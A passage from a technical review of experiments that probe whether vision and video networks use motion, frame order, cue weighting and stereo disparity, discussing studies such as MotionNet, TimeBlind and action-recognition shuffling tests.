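When all the frames are shuffled or the film is frozen, every score is close to the ceiling, so these tests alone would have suggested that training makes no difference. Weaker alterations reveal a large difference. Niimi estimates the threshold, where the score reaches 0.75, by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points. For brightness, four swapped pairs give 0.72 and five give 0.76, so the threshold is about 4.7 pairs. The trained model's threshold is 1.1 pairs, and the untrained model never reaches 0.75. One of the 50 trained versions needed 4.9 swapped pairs, while the others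 needed two at most. With repeated frames, the thresholds are 2.7 for the trained model, 6.0 for brightness and 8.2 for the untrained model.

Slowing the clip also removes content, because every repeated frame pushes a real one off the end. With 11 repeats, the last 11 frames are missing, and the brightness control does better than the trained model, probably because it detects the missing content. Swapping pairs of frames avoids this because the clip keeps the same frames. The number of repeats is also an imperfect measure of the manipulation's strength, because their position matters too. Placing four repeats elsewhere in the clip raised the untrained model's score from 0.59 to 0.67.

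These curves do not show how much the fly model uses frame order, because the classifier measured what someone can read from the cells' responses. Niimi did not test how much the model's estimate of flow changed. The four statistics are also the same for a response and its time-reversed copy, so they are poorly suited to detecting reversal. When the film ran forwards and then backwards, the trained model's responses were no easier to separate than the untrained model's.

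### Cue weights from small conflicts

A graded change in one cue also makes it possible to measure how much that cue counts against another. Suppose that the texture of a surface indicates a slant of 10 degrees, its motion indicates 14, and an observer reports 11. If the answer is a weighted average and motion has the weight *w*, then

10(1 − *w*) + 14*w* = 11

and *w* is 0.25. The observer has moved a quarter of the way from the texture's value to that of the motion.

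This calculation assumes that the texture and motion weights add up to 1, which they may not, because a picture on a flat screen also contains signs that the surface is flat. If texture has a weight of 0.4, motion 0.5 and the signs of flatness 0.1, the answer is again 4 + 7 + 0 = 11, although motion counts twice as much as before. To distinguish the two cases, the experimenter can start with texture and motion both at 10 degrees. An observer with the original weights then reports 10, and one with the new weights reports 9. Changing only the motion cue to 14 degrees raises both answers to 11, an increase of 1 degree for the first observer and 2 for the second. Dividing each increase by the 4-degree change in the cue gives motion weights of 0.25 and 0.5, without assuming that the texture and motion weights add up to 1.

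This is the idea behind perturbation analysis, which *A perturbation analysis of depth perception* (Young, Landy and Maloney, 1993) used to study how people combine texture and motion into one impression of depth. The conflicts between cues have to be small, because if texture indicates 10 degrees and motion 50, an observer may disregard one of them. We would then learn little about ordinary viewing, where the cues nearly agree.

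The weight an observer gives a cue can change with the images. If the errors of the two cues are independent, the most accurate average weights each cue in inverse proportion to the variance of its errors. A weight of 0.25 for motion would then be the most accurate if motion's errors had three times the variance of texture's. Adding noise to the texture should shift weight towards motion. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so one comparison is enough to measure the weight for that input, but the weight can differ between inputs.

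Cues also need a common scale. Disparity, for instance, gives a depth in metres only in combination with the viewing distance. Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995) discuss such conversions, which they call cue promotion, in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*. For a driving network, likewise, it makes little sense to compare the influence of a pixel of disparity with that of a 1 per cent growth in the image of the car ahead until both are expressed in the same unit, such as the closing speed they imply.

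### MotionNet and the influence of contrast on speed

People see low-contrast patterns as moving more slowly than they are, even though an object's contrast doesn't determine its speed. The usual explanation is that people have learned that most things stand still or move slowly, and rely on this expectation when the image is unclear.

Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, tested this explanation with MotionNet, a small network whose training they could control completely. They used 200 photographs to make six-frame clips in which a photograph slides past a 32-by-32-pixel window. The clips had eight directions and eight speeds, from 0.8 to 3.8 pixels per frame, all equally common. The network, which had a single layer of 128 motion filters, had to identify which of the 64 combinations of direction and speed each clip showed. It was right on about 80 per cent of new clips and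 about 50 per cent of clips from a film of a drive through a city. Guessing would be right 1.56 per cent of the time.

Rideaux and Welchman then tested the network on moving gratings at five low contrasts. Its speed estimates fell as contrast decreased, as people's do. The network could not have learned this from an excess of slow motion, because its training data had no such excess.

They traced the error to the network's offsets, the fixed numbers that units add to the weighted sums of their inputs. An offset of 1 makes little difference to a sum of 10, but it doubles a sum of 1. So when contrast falls, the inputs shrink and the offsets have more influence. MotionNet's offsets favoured slow speeds, with a correlation of −0.99 between a unit's offset and the speed it represented.

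The reason is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. Over six frames, the slowest clips shift the image by 4 pixels and the fastest by 19, so a fast clip brings more of the photograph into view and its pixel values vary more. In 5,000 sample clips, speed had a correlation of 0.19 with contrast measured over all pixels and frames. The correlation is weak, but it makes low contrast a cue to slow motion, and training had rewarded the network for using that cue. The link between speed and the amount of scene covered complicates every speed test.

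Rideaux and Welchman confirmed this by training new networks on altered clips, ten for each alteration. When they reversed the relationship, so that slow clips had more contrast than fast ones, the new networks judged low-contrast patterns to be faster. Blurring the photographs, which makes neighbouring pixels more alike, strengthened the bias towards slow speeds, and sharpening them weakened it. Changing how common each speed was did not remove the bias. Even networks trained with twice as many clips at the fastest speed as at the slowest underestimated speed at low contrast.

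They also tested eight people with a pattern whose speed fluctuated around a constant average. The fluctuation made their judgments more uncertain than low contrast did, so an expectation of slow motion should have had more influence. But only the low-contrast pattern looked reliably slower. Eight people are too few to rule out a small effect of the fluctuation, but the clear difference between the two conditions counts against the usual explanation.

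As MotionNet illustrates, a network that estimates speed may also give lower values at low contrast. A single low-contrast clip might therefore not show whether the driving network's throttle depends on a speed estimate or on variance. A response curve could, because contrast and speed offset each other at a fixed rate in variance, whereas in an estimate with a bias like MotionNet's, that rate need not be the same at every contrast.

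MotionNet's responses to direction have a similar source. Many of its filters responded most strongly to horizontal or vertical motion, although all directions were equally common in training. When Rideaux and Welchman turned the photographs by 45 degrees before training, the filters responded most strongly to diagonal motion. When they trained on round dots instead, there was no such bias. The bias came from the many horizontal and vertical edges in photographs. The network's filters for fast motion were also more precise about direction than those for slow motion. To test whether aliasing caused this, Rideaux and Welchman trained and tested more networks on images without fine detail, and found the same pattern.

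### Reversing contrast from frame to frame

The reverse-phi manipulation moves a pattern while turning its light parts dark and its dark parts light, which makes people see it move in the opposite direction. Rideaux and Welchman (2021), in *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains*, tried this on a new version of MotionNet that outputs horizontal and vertical velocity as numbers instead of choosing from a list. They showed it white dots that jumped to a new position and turned black. The units in both layers reversed their preferred directions, as neurons in macaques do. The network also overestimated the speed of small jumps and underestimated that of large ones.

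Rideaux and Welchman attribute this to how well the reversed pattern matches filters for the opposite direction. With small jumps, these filters respond much more than the filters for the true direction, but the difference shrinks with larger jumps.

The sampling rule gives the same result for a grating. Swapping light and dark shifts a grating by half a cycle. With *k* = 0.1, a jump of 1 pixel is a shift of 0.1 cycles, and the reversal makes it 0.6, which is equivalent to −0.4, or 4 pixels backwards. A jump of 4 pixels becomes 0.9 cycles, or −0.1, which is 1 pixel backwards. Dots contain many spatial frequencies, so these numbers do not carry over to the experiment, but the pattern does. One would expect this speed error if the network responds to motion as a filter does, and it would be hard to explain if the network tracked each dot.

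### Masking bands of spatial frequency

The sampling limit depends on how fine a pattern is, so it helps to know which level of detail a network uses. Spatial frequency measures the level of detail as the number of light-dark cycles per pixel or per image. An octave is a range over which frequency doubles, such as 7 to 14 cycles per image.

One way to find which spatial frequencies an observer uses is to add noise to a single band and test whether recognition gets worse. Noise in a band that the observer does not use should have no effect. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) applies this method, called critical band masking, to people and networks recognising objects in ImageNet photographs. The band that the networks used was two to four times as wide as the one people used, so noise that was too coarse or too fine to affect people still made the networks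 fail.

Properties of the band accounted for 51 per cent of the variation between networks in shape bias, the tendency to go by shape instead of texture. Among networks trained to resist adversarial changes (small edits designed to mislead them), the band's properties accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in how well the networks resisted those changes. The paper suggests that narrowing the band could make networks more robust, but adversarial training made networks more robust while widening their bands, which does not fit well with that suggestion. The paper leaves open whether the link is causal.

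Removing a band is gentler than adding noise to it, because it takes information away without adding anything false. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on networks that look for tumours in images of prostate tissue. Each piece of tissue had an ordinary colour image, taken after staining, and an infrared image with ten channels that carry chemical information. Although the infrared images should contain more information, networks trained on them were right only 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for networks trained on the stained-tissue images.

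To find out why, Oh and colleagues removed seven octave bands one at a time, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. They measured how much the network's probabilities changed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. The divergence is more sensitive than accuracy. For example, if the probability of a tumour falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the network's answer is still "tumour", but the divergence is about 0.09 bits out of a possible 1.

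For the networks trained on stained tissue, the finest frequency band produced 51 per cent of the total response. For those trained on infrared images, over 70 per cent came from frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, which show only broad patches. Oh and colleagues also altered colour, texture and shape, each at five levels of severity. Colour, meaning the balance between channels, accounted for 79 per cent of the infrared networks' response, shape for 20 per cent and texture for 1 per cent. These figures sum the responses across all five levels, so they show the overall size of each effect but not how it changed with severity.

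A lack of fine detail in the infrared images probably does not fully explain why the networks responded so little when a fine band was removed. When Oh and colleagues trained new networks on images reduced to a single average colour, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points for stained tissue but by less than half a point for infrared, so the infrared networks had gained almost nothing from spatial detail. The infrared images did contain such detail, because another network could convert them into imitations of stained tissue, and classifiers trained on these imitations reached 83.2 per cent accuracy. Oh and colleagues conclude that the chemical signal was so easy to learn, and good enough for most of the training images, that the networks could do well in training without learning about the structure of the tissue.

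## Changing frame order, and showing motion without appearance

An experimenter can also change the order of the frames without altering the frames themselves. Shuffling them brought the driving network's steering to about zero but hardly changed its throttle. Shuffling is also common in research on action recognition, the task of naming what happens in a short clip. A network can receive a whole video and still use only information that a single frame contains.

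### What each manipulation removes and adds

Besides shuffling and reversal, researchers use two manipulations that keep only one frame of a clip. Freezing repeats that frame until it fills the clip. A single-frame test gives the network that frame alone. If the network requires several frames, researchers give the frame to a separate network for still images instead.

| Manipulation | Keeps | Removes | Adds |
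|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Every frame, and the variance of each pixel | Order, smooth motion and its direction | Large jumps and flicker |
| Reversal | Every frame, its neighbours and the speed of motion | The true direction of motion | Events that may never happen, such as smoke gathering |
| Freezing | One frame | All motion, and whatever only the other frames contain | A clear sign that nothing moves |
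| Single frame | One frame | The same as freezing | An unusually short input |

In a frozen clip every pixel stays constant, so each pixel's variance over time is zero. If the driving network's throttle follows this variance, freezing a clip should lower the throttle sharply, even though shuffling the frames did not.

Freezing a clip replaces its motion with evidence of stillness. Suppose a network has to tell whether a person is shaking a cup or holding it still. A frozen clip of the shaking looks exactly like holding, so the network should change its answer even if it judges motion correctly. A single frame is consistent with either action, so it is the fairer test here.

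Shuffling adds motion that the scene never had. Two frames drawn at random from a clip of *n* frames are (*n* + 1)/3 frames apart on average. In a shuffled 16-frame clip, an object that moved 2 pixels per frame before shuffling now jumps about 11 pixels between frames, sometimes forwards and sometimes backwards. On average, fewer than one frame is still followed by the frame that originally came next. A network with motion filters therefore receives strong, contradictory motion signals, although the experimenter may have wanted it to receive none.

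Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019), in *Only Time Can Tell*, met this problem with human viewers. Shuffled clips are uncomfortable to watch, and the visual system still tends to link successive frames into motion. They therefore showed the frames alternately in the left and right halves of the screen, keeping the unused half black. This looks like a slide show, with every frame intact but no impression of real or false motion. For networks, processing each frame separately and averaging the results has a similar effect.

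They preferred shuffling the frames to showing a single frame because a single frame also lacks whatever appears only in the others. The choice of frame also matters because, as they note, Huang and colleagues (2018) found in *What Makes a Video a Video* that some frames make an action easier to recognise than others. Huang and colleagues also argued that naive tests overstate the role of motion, and built tests that disturb the rest of the input less.

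### Shuffling at test time and in training

Shuffling the frames within each test clip shows whether a trained network's output depends on frame order. Training a new network on shuffled clips shows how well a network can learn the task without frame order.

Testing a trained network on shuffled clips can give a different result from training a new network on them. Suppose a network is right on 80 per cent of ordered clips and 50 per cent of shuffled ones, while a new network trained on shuffled clips reaches 78 per cent on them. The task then hardly requires frame order, but the original network depended on it, or at least could not cope with the abrupt changes that shuffling creates between frames. The new network was trained on clips with these changes, so they explain less of any drop in its accuracy.

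If the original network had kept its 80 per cent on shuffled clips, that would have shown that the task can be done without frame order, and no retraining would be needed. If a network retrained on shuffled clips then scored lower, that would only show that the training had gone badly.

### Actions that need frame order

Zhou, Andonian and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos*, compared networks that can use frame order with networks that cannot. Their temporal relation network first turns each of a few frames into a list of numbers, *f*ᵢ. It then combines the frames in pairs:

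relation = *h*(Σᵢ<ⱼ *g*(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ))

Here *g* and *h* are small networks, and frame *i* always comes before frame *j*. The full version adds similar sums over groups of three to eight frames. The network is sensitive to order because *g* can give a different result when two frames trade places, unlike the squared differences in a pixel's variance. The comparison network averaged the frames' numbers, so shuffling could not affect it.

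Something-Something is a collection of clips in which volunteers perform 174 simple actions with household objects. On this data set, averaging seven frames instead of two raised accuracy from 16.7 to 18.5 per cent, while the relation network improved from 22.2 to 31.0 per cent with the same increase in frames. Extra frames therefore helped little when their order was ignored. Zhou and colleagues then compared the two methods on six data sets, giving each method eight frames.

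| Data set | Source of the clips | Averaging | Relation network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | YouTube | 82.69 | 83.83 | +1.14 |
| Kinetics | YouTube | 63.34 | 63.18 | −0.16 |
| Moments in Time | YouTube | 24.11 | 25.94 | +1.83 |
| Something-Something | Recorded for the data set | 19.53 | 34.44 | +14.91 |
| Jester (hand gestures) | Recorded for the data set | 85.41 | 95.31 | +9.90 |
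| Charades (household activities) | Recorded for the data set | 11.32 | 25.20 | +13.88 |

The relation network also has extra layers to train, which might account for part of its advantage. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained the relation network on shuffled frames. It did much worse than with ordered frames on Something-Something, but there was no difference on UCF101.

They suggest that the YouTube clips are mostly cut from the middle of an ongoing activity, whereas each recorded clip contains one action with a clear start and end. Someone playing a violin looks much the same at every moment, but telling whether a person is opening or closing a box requires knowing which state came first.

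Shuffling the frames reduced accuracy most for large movements in one direction, such as moving something down. Accuracy rose slightly for some nearly static actions, such as putting something that can't roll onto a slope, where it stays. The network with ordered frames often classified "pretending to throw something" as "throwing something", and Zhou and colleagues think a strong impression of motion caused this error. Averaging accuracy over all 174 actions hides such opposite effects, much as opposite changes cancel in an average output.

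Whether a data set needs frame order is a different question from whether a given network uses it. To test this for data sets without relying on any network, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues showed people ordered and shuffled clips from Kinetics and Something-Something, and had them choose among 5 to 15 similar actions. Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy for ski jumping by 73 percentage points, as viewers confused it with other kinds of skiing. Facial actions such as sneezing and yawning were also hard to tell apart.

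Sevilla-Lara and colleagues counted an action as temporal if people recognised it more than 70 per cent of the time with the frames in order, and if shuffling the frames lowered their accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on Kinetics or 60 on Something-Something. Actions that viewers often gave as a wrong answer in these cases also counted. They compared the resulting 50 temporal actions with 50 static ones, for which shuffling made the least difference. The separation is not perfect, since lifting one end of something and letting it drop is on both published lists.

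Each network's score was its accuracy on the temporal actions minus its accuracy on the static ones. A network that processed frames one at a time scored 1.1 points. I3D, the most accurate network overall at 51.5 per cent, scored only 3.6, while the less accurate R3D scored 5.2. I3D started from filters learned on photographs, which may have biased it towards static cues. Networks that received optical flow instead of colour images scored between 6.3 and 9.5.

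The effect of shuffling also depended on the training data. Earlier studies had found that shuffling the frames of test clips lowers the accuracy of many video networks surprisingly little. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, R(2+1)D, one on temporal actions and the other on static actions, then shuffled the test clips. Accuracy fell much further for the network trained on temporal actions. A small drop is therefore no evidence that a design cannot use frame order, because the training may never have rewarded using it.

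A network may not need motion to recognise an action, even one that people cannot recognise unless the frames are in order. Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, tested the network TimeSformer on the 32 temporal actions from Kinetics. It was right on 80.9 per cent of the original clips. When software removed the people and filled in the background, the network kept 77 per cent of that accuracy (about 62 per cent correct). When the people were visible against a plain colour, it kept 23 per cent (about 19 per cent correct).

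When the experimenters put the person from one clip in front of the background from another, the network classified the person's action correctly in 9.6 per cent of cases. Of its errors, 36.3 per cent matched the background clip's action. Plain-coloured backgrounds are unlike anything in the training data, so the result with people alone may make that cue seem weaker than it is. The result with empty scenes is harder to dispute, because the network could not have reached 62 per cent accuracy on them without using the background.

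Both findings can be true because the viewers and the network faced different tasks. The viewers had to choose among similar actions without first studying thousands of labelled clips from the same collection. Training can teach a network that certain slopes, halls or stages go with certain actions. Even if a test shows that people need frame order, a network still has to be tested separately.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used shuffled and frozen clips to train one part of their system. A penalty then pushed the main network's internal features to be statistically independent of that part's features. With one variant, the share of its accuracy that the network kept on clips without people fell from 77.0 to 66.5 per cent, while accuracy on normal clips fell from 80.9 to 73.9 per cent. A shuffled clip still preserves how much each pixel changes, but the method treats it as purely static,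 so the penalty may also discourage a network from using how much things move.

### Questions about video

Models that answer written questions about a video may also use the wording of the question as a shortcut, because it can make one answer more likely. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set that controls for both question wording and static cues. Each of its 600 items has two clips and two questions. The clips show the same objects in the same setting and differ only in what happens over time, for example whether a person shakes a cup or holds it still. The right answer to each question is different for the two clips.

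An item counts as solved only if the model answers all four combinations of clip and question correctly. Random guessing would solve 6.3 per cent of items. People solved 98.2 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 48.2 per cent and GPT-5 46.3 per cent, although GPT-5 answered 77.3 per cent of individual questions correctly. Both models date from 2025, so these scores don't measure the strongest models of late 2026.

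Three manipulations of GPT-5's input tested whether the items really depend on order.

| Input to GPT-5 | Single answers correct | Items solved |
|---|---|---|
| Clip in order | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| Question only | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |

The share of solved items fell below that of random guessing, which can happen even if the model doesn't choose wrong answers more often than right ones. If its answers depended only on the question, it would give the same answer for both clips, and exactly one would be right. It would then get 50 per cent of single answers right but solve no items, whereas random guesses vary from clip to clip and are sometimes right for both.

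The shuffling result contrasts with the driving experiments in which Qwen3-VL estimated a car's speed almost as well from shuffled frames as from ordered ones. This contrast can be explained by the difference between the tasks, because the amount of change across frames indicates speed but not whether something is opening or closing. However, some pairs in *TimeBlind* differ in how far or how forcefully something moves, and a set of frames may reveal such differences in any order. For instance, if the cup is in a different place in each frame, somebody must have moved it. An ideal observer of shuffled frames should therefore do somewhat better than chance, so it is odd that GPT-5 did not. Either it could not use the amount of change, or shuffling impaired its performance in other ways.

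Li and colleagues conclude that solving the items requires strict temporal understanding. The checks support this for GPT-5, but another model might find static cues that GPT-5 missed.

The models' failures on ordered clips may also have more than one cause. By default, the models received one frame per second, which can miss a quick shake or make it look irregular. At five frames per second, Gemini 3 Pro solved 56.2 per cent of items and GPT-5 solved 51.0. At ten, they fell back to 49.7 and 49.3. More frames helped at first, so missing information was part of the problem, but the decline at ten shows that the models did not make full use of the frames they received. GPT-5 did worst on attributes such as speed and force, solving 32.4 per cent of items, compared with 58.3 per cent for simple events.

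### Playing clips backwards

Reversal gives the clearest result when the reversed clip shows a normal event with a different label. Reversing a clip of a hand turning counterclockwise makes the hand turn clockwise, so a network that uses the direction of motion should change its answer to "clockwise". Both events are familiar from training, and every frame is real. But a reversed clip of a falling glass shows an event that never happens, so the output may change because the event is strange.

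Many movements look almost the same played forwards or backwards. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether three-second clips ran forwards or backwards, using 360 clips from the *Moments in Time* dataset. They were right 81.3 to 85.1 per cent of the time for five kinds of motion, including falling, walking or driving forwards, and dividing material by hand, but only 61.1 per cent of the time for back-and-forth motion. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The resulting test for vision-language models leaves out back-and-forth motion and keeps only clips on which people largely agreed.

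Anyone who reverses clips to test a network needs to select them in a similar way. A clip of a person on a swing looks much the same in reverse, so even a network that is highly sensitive to direction may give the same output for both versions. Reversing such clips is still useful as a control, because it changes the frame order without changing much of the information a viewer gets from them.

A network may also detect reversal from cues unrelated to the event. In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell playback direction and found that it relied partly on black borders and camera motion. For example, if camera operators zoom in more often than they zoom out, a network can guess the direction from the zoom alone. High accuracy on this task therefore does not prove that a network has learned how objects fall or smoke spreads.

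How the question about direction is asked also matters. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) presents one clip and asks whether it runs forwards or backwards. A model strongly biased toward answering "forward" could seem insensitive to direction even if it detects some signs of reversal. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a training task that joins a clip to its reversed copy, with two seconds of black in between, and asks which part runs in reverse. A preference for "forward" no longer affects the answer, though a preference for the first part still could. Psychophysicists use similar two-part trials with people to reduce the effect of response bias.

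These questions test whether a model can report the direction of time, not whether it uses direction when answering other questions. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* comes closer to testing this by adding questions about playback direction to a model's training and measuring the change on a separate set of video questions. An improvement would suggest that sensitivity to direction helps with other tasks, but would not show which cue the model had learned to use to judge direction.

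A model may also give the wrong direction because it has registered the motion but cannot connect it with a word such as "left". *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) examines models that fail to report the direction of motion. It uses versions of the clips with a different colour along each edge of the frame, or with the words "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right" written there. These labels let a model relate an object's position to a named edge. If they improve the answers, the model's difficulty was at least partly in naming the direction. However, a model could then solve the task by comparing the object's positions in two frames, without any motion filter.

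### Recognising players by how they move

The manipulations so far have removed or reversed motion. Isolation instead keeps motion and removes appearance. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues recall a classic demonstration by Gunnar Johansson, who put small lights on people's joints and showed that viewers could recognise an action from the moving dots alone, although a single picture of the dots means little.

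Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, used a less drastic reduction to test whether networks can recognise people by how they move. They collected 4,583 clips of free throws by 120 professional basketball players. Everyone performs the same action, so the action cannot identify the player. Each clip has three versions: the player in full colour without the background, a silhouette, and a skeleton of lines between the joints.

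Lei and colleagues trained a separate network for each version. Three network designs identified the player in 97.5 to 98.6 per cent of new clips with full images, and in 95.5 to 98.4 per cent with silhouettes. To see the effect of frame order, the researchers trained and tested two of the designs again on shuffled clips.

| Network and input | Ordered | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEV2, full images | 98.04% | 96.93% |
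| UniFormerV2, full images | 97.49% | 93.85% |
| VideoMAEV2, silhouettes | 95.46% | 43.78% |
| UniFormerV2, silhouettes | 95.67% | 80.80% |

They take the larger losses with silhouettes as a sign that those networks rely on the order of movements. But the networks were retrained on the shuffled clips, so the numbers measure what a network can learn without order. The drop to 43.78 per cent also overstates how much information shuffling removed, because an image network, DINOv3, identified the player 90.4 per cent of the time when Lei and colleagues gave it the same silhouette frames as separate still pictures.

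Most of VideoMAEV2's loss must then come from how it handles shuffled input, possibly because its first step merges each two neighbouring frames, so shuffling blends moments from different parts of the throw. UniFormerV2's result is also below the image network's. For silhouettes, frame order is probably worth closer to the 5 points between DINOv3 and the video networks given ordered frames than to the 52 points VideoMAEV2 lost, although DINOv3 also differs from the video networks in other ways.

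Silhouettes do not isolate motion either. DINOv3 was right 77.2 per cent of the time when given one silhouette from the start of the throw, so build and posture evidently reveal much about who is shooting. Lei and colleagues blurred the outlines to test whether exact body shape mattered, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 to 3.4 points. This rules out a dependence on fine contours, but the blur would preserve other cues, such as height relative to width or the angle of the arms.

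Skeletons contain even less appearance, and accuracy on them depended heavily on the network's design. MViTv2 still identified 97.8 per cent of the players and UniFormerV2 87.9, but VideoMAEV2 only 25.1. MViTv2's result shows that the joints carry enough information to identify players, but Lei and colleagues might have concluded the opposite if they had tested only VideoMAEV2. A network may fail with an isolated cue because it has difficulty with an unusual kind of picture, and testing several designs is one way to check.

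None of this establishes what the networks trained on full images use, since they never received a silhouette. Better evidence comes from a split of the data in which each player wore a different jersey in the test clips than in the training clips. On this split, the accuracy of the full-image networks fell to between 1.3 and 22.9 per cent (guessing would give 0.8), while the networks trained on silhouettes kept 84.4 to 89.1 per cent. The full images contain everything that the silhouettes do, including the way a player shoots, which did not change with the jersey. So the full-image networks had learned to rely mainly on clothing, although a more lasting cue was available.

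The small losses in the table show that a network can learn to recognise players from full images without frame order, but the original full-image networks, which were trained on clips in order, may still have used the order to some extent. It would be worth checking this by shuffling their test clips.

### Stimuli in which only motion carries the answer

Random dots can isolate motion more strictly. Dots at random positions fill the screen, and those inside an invisible outline, say of a cup, move left while the others move right. Each frame alone is noise, and the cup appears only when the frames play in sequence. The network should perform at chance on single frames, which is a simple check that they contain no static cue.

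Both groups of dots need to move at the same speed. If the background stood still, the pixels inside the outline would vary more than those outside. A network could then find the cup from the variance of each pixel, as in the suggested explanation of throttle, without detecting direction. When the two groups move at the same speed in opposite directions, variance is the same everywhere, so the network needs direction to find the cup.

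As with any isolated cue, success shows that motion is sufficient, but not that the network uses it in ordinary video, where appearance is often easier to learn. Failure shows even less, because most networks were never trained on moving noise. Results are more informative when some networks succeed and others fail after the same kind of training. *Object segmentation from common fate* (Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge, 2024) found that networks whose first stage was a set of motion-energy filters, which respond to light and dark patterns drifting in a particular direction, separated figures from backgrounds in random dots better than leading optical flow methods did.

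Motion contains more than one cue. When a patterned object crosses the screen, a visual system can respond to the drifting pattern, as motion-energy filters do, or follow the object's outline from place to place, which is called feature tracking. The two cues normally agree. William Warren's group at Brown University separated them by making the texture on a group of virtual objects move with or against the outlines. People who had to walk with the group mostly followed the outlines. Blurring the outlines weakened their responses when the texture moved the opposite way, but not when it moved the same way. They evidently combined both cues, relying more on the texture as the outlines became harder to see.

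Zhu, Serre and Warren (2024), in *Do CNNs Trained on Self-Motion Videos Develop Sensitivity*, tested DorsalNet, the network that learned to predict its own movement through a simulated environment, on these displays. Like people, it responded more when texture and outline moved together. But blurring the outlines widened the gap between the two conditions only for people.

In *Comparing a Dual-stream Architecture with Single-stream CNNs to Simulate Vision* (2025), Zhu and colleagues trained several video networks to estimate the heading and speed of moving objects. When the outlines were blurred, the estimates of four networks fell in both conditions, as did those of a standard motion-energy model. SlowFast, which has separate streams for slow changes in fine detail and fast changes in coarse detail, did not reproduce the human pattern either. They conclude that none of the networks tracks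 features as people do.

Both reports are short conference abstracts, and the networks were trained only on objects whose texture moved with them, never on objects whose texture moved differently. Even so, the results fit the interpretation that the driving network steers using flow filters. They make it less likely that a network of this kind tracks the position of objects from the first frame to the last, but they don't rule it out.

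### Still images that seem to move

In the Rotating Snakes illusion, a printed picture of coloured rings appears to turn. Each ring repeats a sequence of light and dark patches with unequal steps in brightness, and the impression is strongest just after the eyes move. Unlike stimuli that isolate motion by removing appearance, this picture contains no motion, only a pattern that produces a motion signal in people.

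Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, showed ten motion-estimation models still pictures that people see as rotating. The models received identical frames, a picture that appeared suddenly on a blank screen, or a picture that jumped by 15 to 120 pixels to imitate an eye movement. As a control, they rearranged the patches within each repeating unit, which stops people from seeing rotation but keeps the overall layout. They also rotated a control picture for real to check that the models could represent rotation, and all but one could.

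To measure agreement with human perception, they compared the flow *P*ᵢ that a model reported at each point with the flow *R*ᵢ of a real counterclockwise rotation:

ρ = Σᵢ *P*ᵢ · *R*ᵢ / (‖*P*‖ ‖*R*‖)

The value is 1 if every arrow points the right way with the right relative length, and −1 if the rotation is reversed. The measure leaves out the picture's jump because people see the rotation after the eye movement, not during it. A model that correctly outputs only the jump scores zero, since a uniform shift matches the rotation's direction on one side of the disc and opposes it on the other. A model that outputs the rotation plus an equally strong shift scores 0.71. Some low scores may therefore come from models that correctly detected the jump.

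Most models scored near zero. With identical frames, the conventional models estimated little or no motion, and with jumps they estimated mainly the jump. Only the Dual model showed partial counterclockwise rotation, mostly after small jumps and for grey and blue-yellow pictures. For red-green pictures, its estimates often went in the opposite direction. The rearranged pictures gave values near zero, so the effect depended on the order of the brightness steps, not just on the jump.

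Dual has one pathway with motion-energy filters and a second that learns more complex features from colour video. Rosario and colleagues retrained it without each pathway in turn. Both versions still got real rotation right, but their agreement with people on the illusion fell substantially. Two other designs, retrained on the same data as Dual, also got real rotation right but agreed with people on the illusion much less than Dual did, so differences in training data cannot explain the whole result.

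A model that reports no rotation in a printed picture is correct, so failing this test indicates that the model computes motion differently from people, not that it doesn't use motion. Dual partly succeeded because, after a jump, a fixed arrangement of light and dark patches was enough to make it report rotation that was not there. Experimenters who test such a model with ordinary clips should therefore not assume that every change in its motion output comes from a change in the motion.

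## Changing stereo disparity and the depth cues in a single image

The two images of a stereo pair differ because the cameras are in different places, much as two frames of a clip differ because the camera has moved. Experimenters can therefore manipulate the pair as they would frames, by repeating one image, swapping the two, or changing the disparity between them. The effects are easier to predict than those of shuffling frames, because a simple formula relates disparity to distance.

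### From distance to pixels

Imagine two identical cameras side by side, pointing in the same direction, with a distance *B* between them. A point lies at distance *Z* ahead and *X* to the right of the left camera. By similar triangles, it appears *fX*/*Z* pixels to the right of the centre of the left image, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. The right camera is *B* further to the right, so in its image the point appears at *f*(*X* − *B*)/*Z*. The disparity is the difference between the two positions:

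*d* = *fX*/*Z* − *f*(*X* − *B*)/*Z* = *fB*/*Z*

If *f* is 500 pixels and the cameras are 6.5 cm apart, roughly the distance between human eyes, the disparity is 16.25 pixels at 2 metres, about 8.1 pixels at 4 metres and only 1.6 pixels at 20 metres. If the measured disparity is one pixel too small, an object at 2 metres seems to be at 2.13 metres, one at 4 metres at 4.56 metres, and one at 20 metres at 52 metres. A network may therefore use disparity for nearby objects and other cues for distant ones, and a test that averages over all distances would hide this.

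The table shows what several manipulations do to two objects, one at 2 metres and the other at 4.

| Pair | Disparity of the near object | Disparity of the far object | Distances signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16.25 | 8.13 | 2 m and 4 m |
| Identical | 0 | 0 | infinite for both |
| Swapped | −16.25 | −8.13 | none in front of the cameras |
| Swapped, then shifted by 24.38 pixels | 8.13 | 16.25 | 4 m and 2 m |
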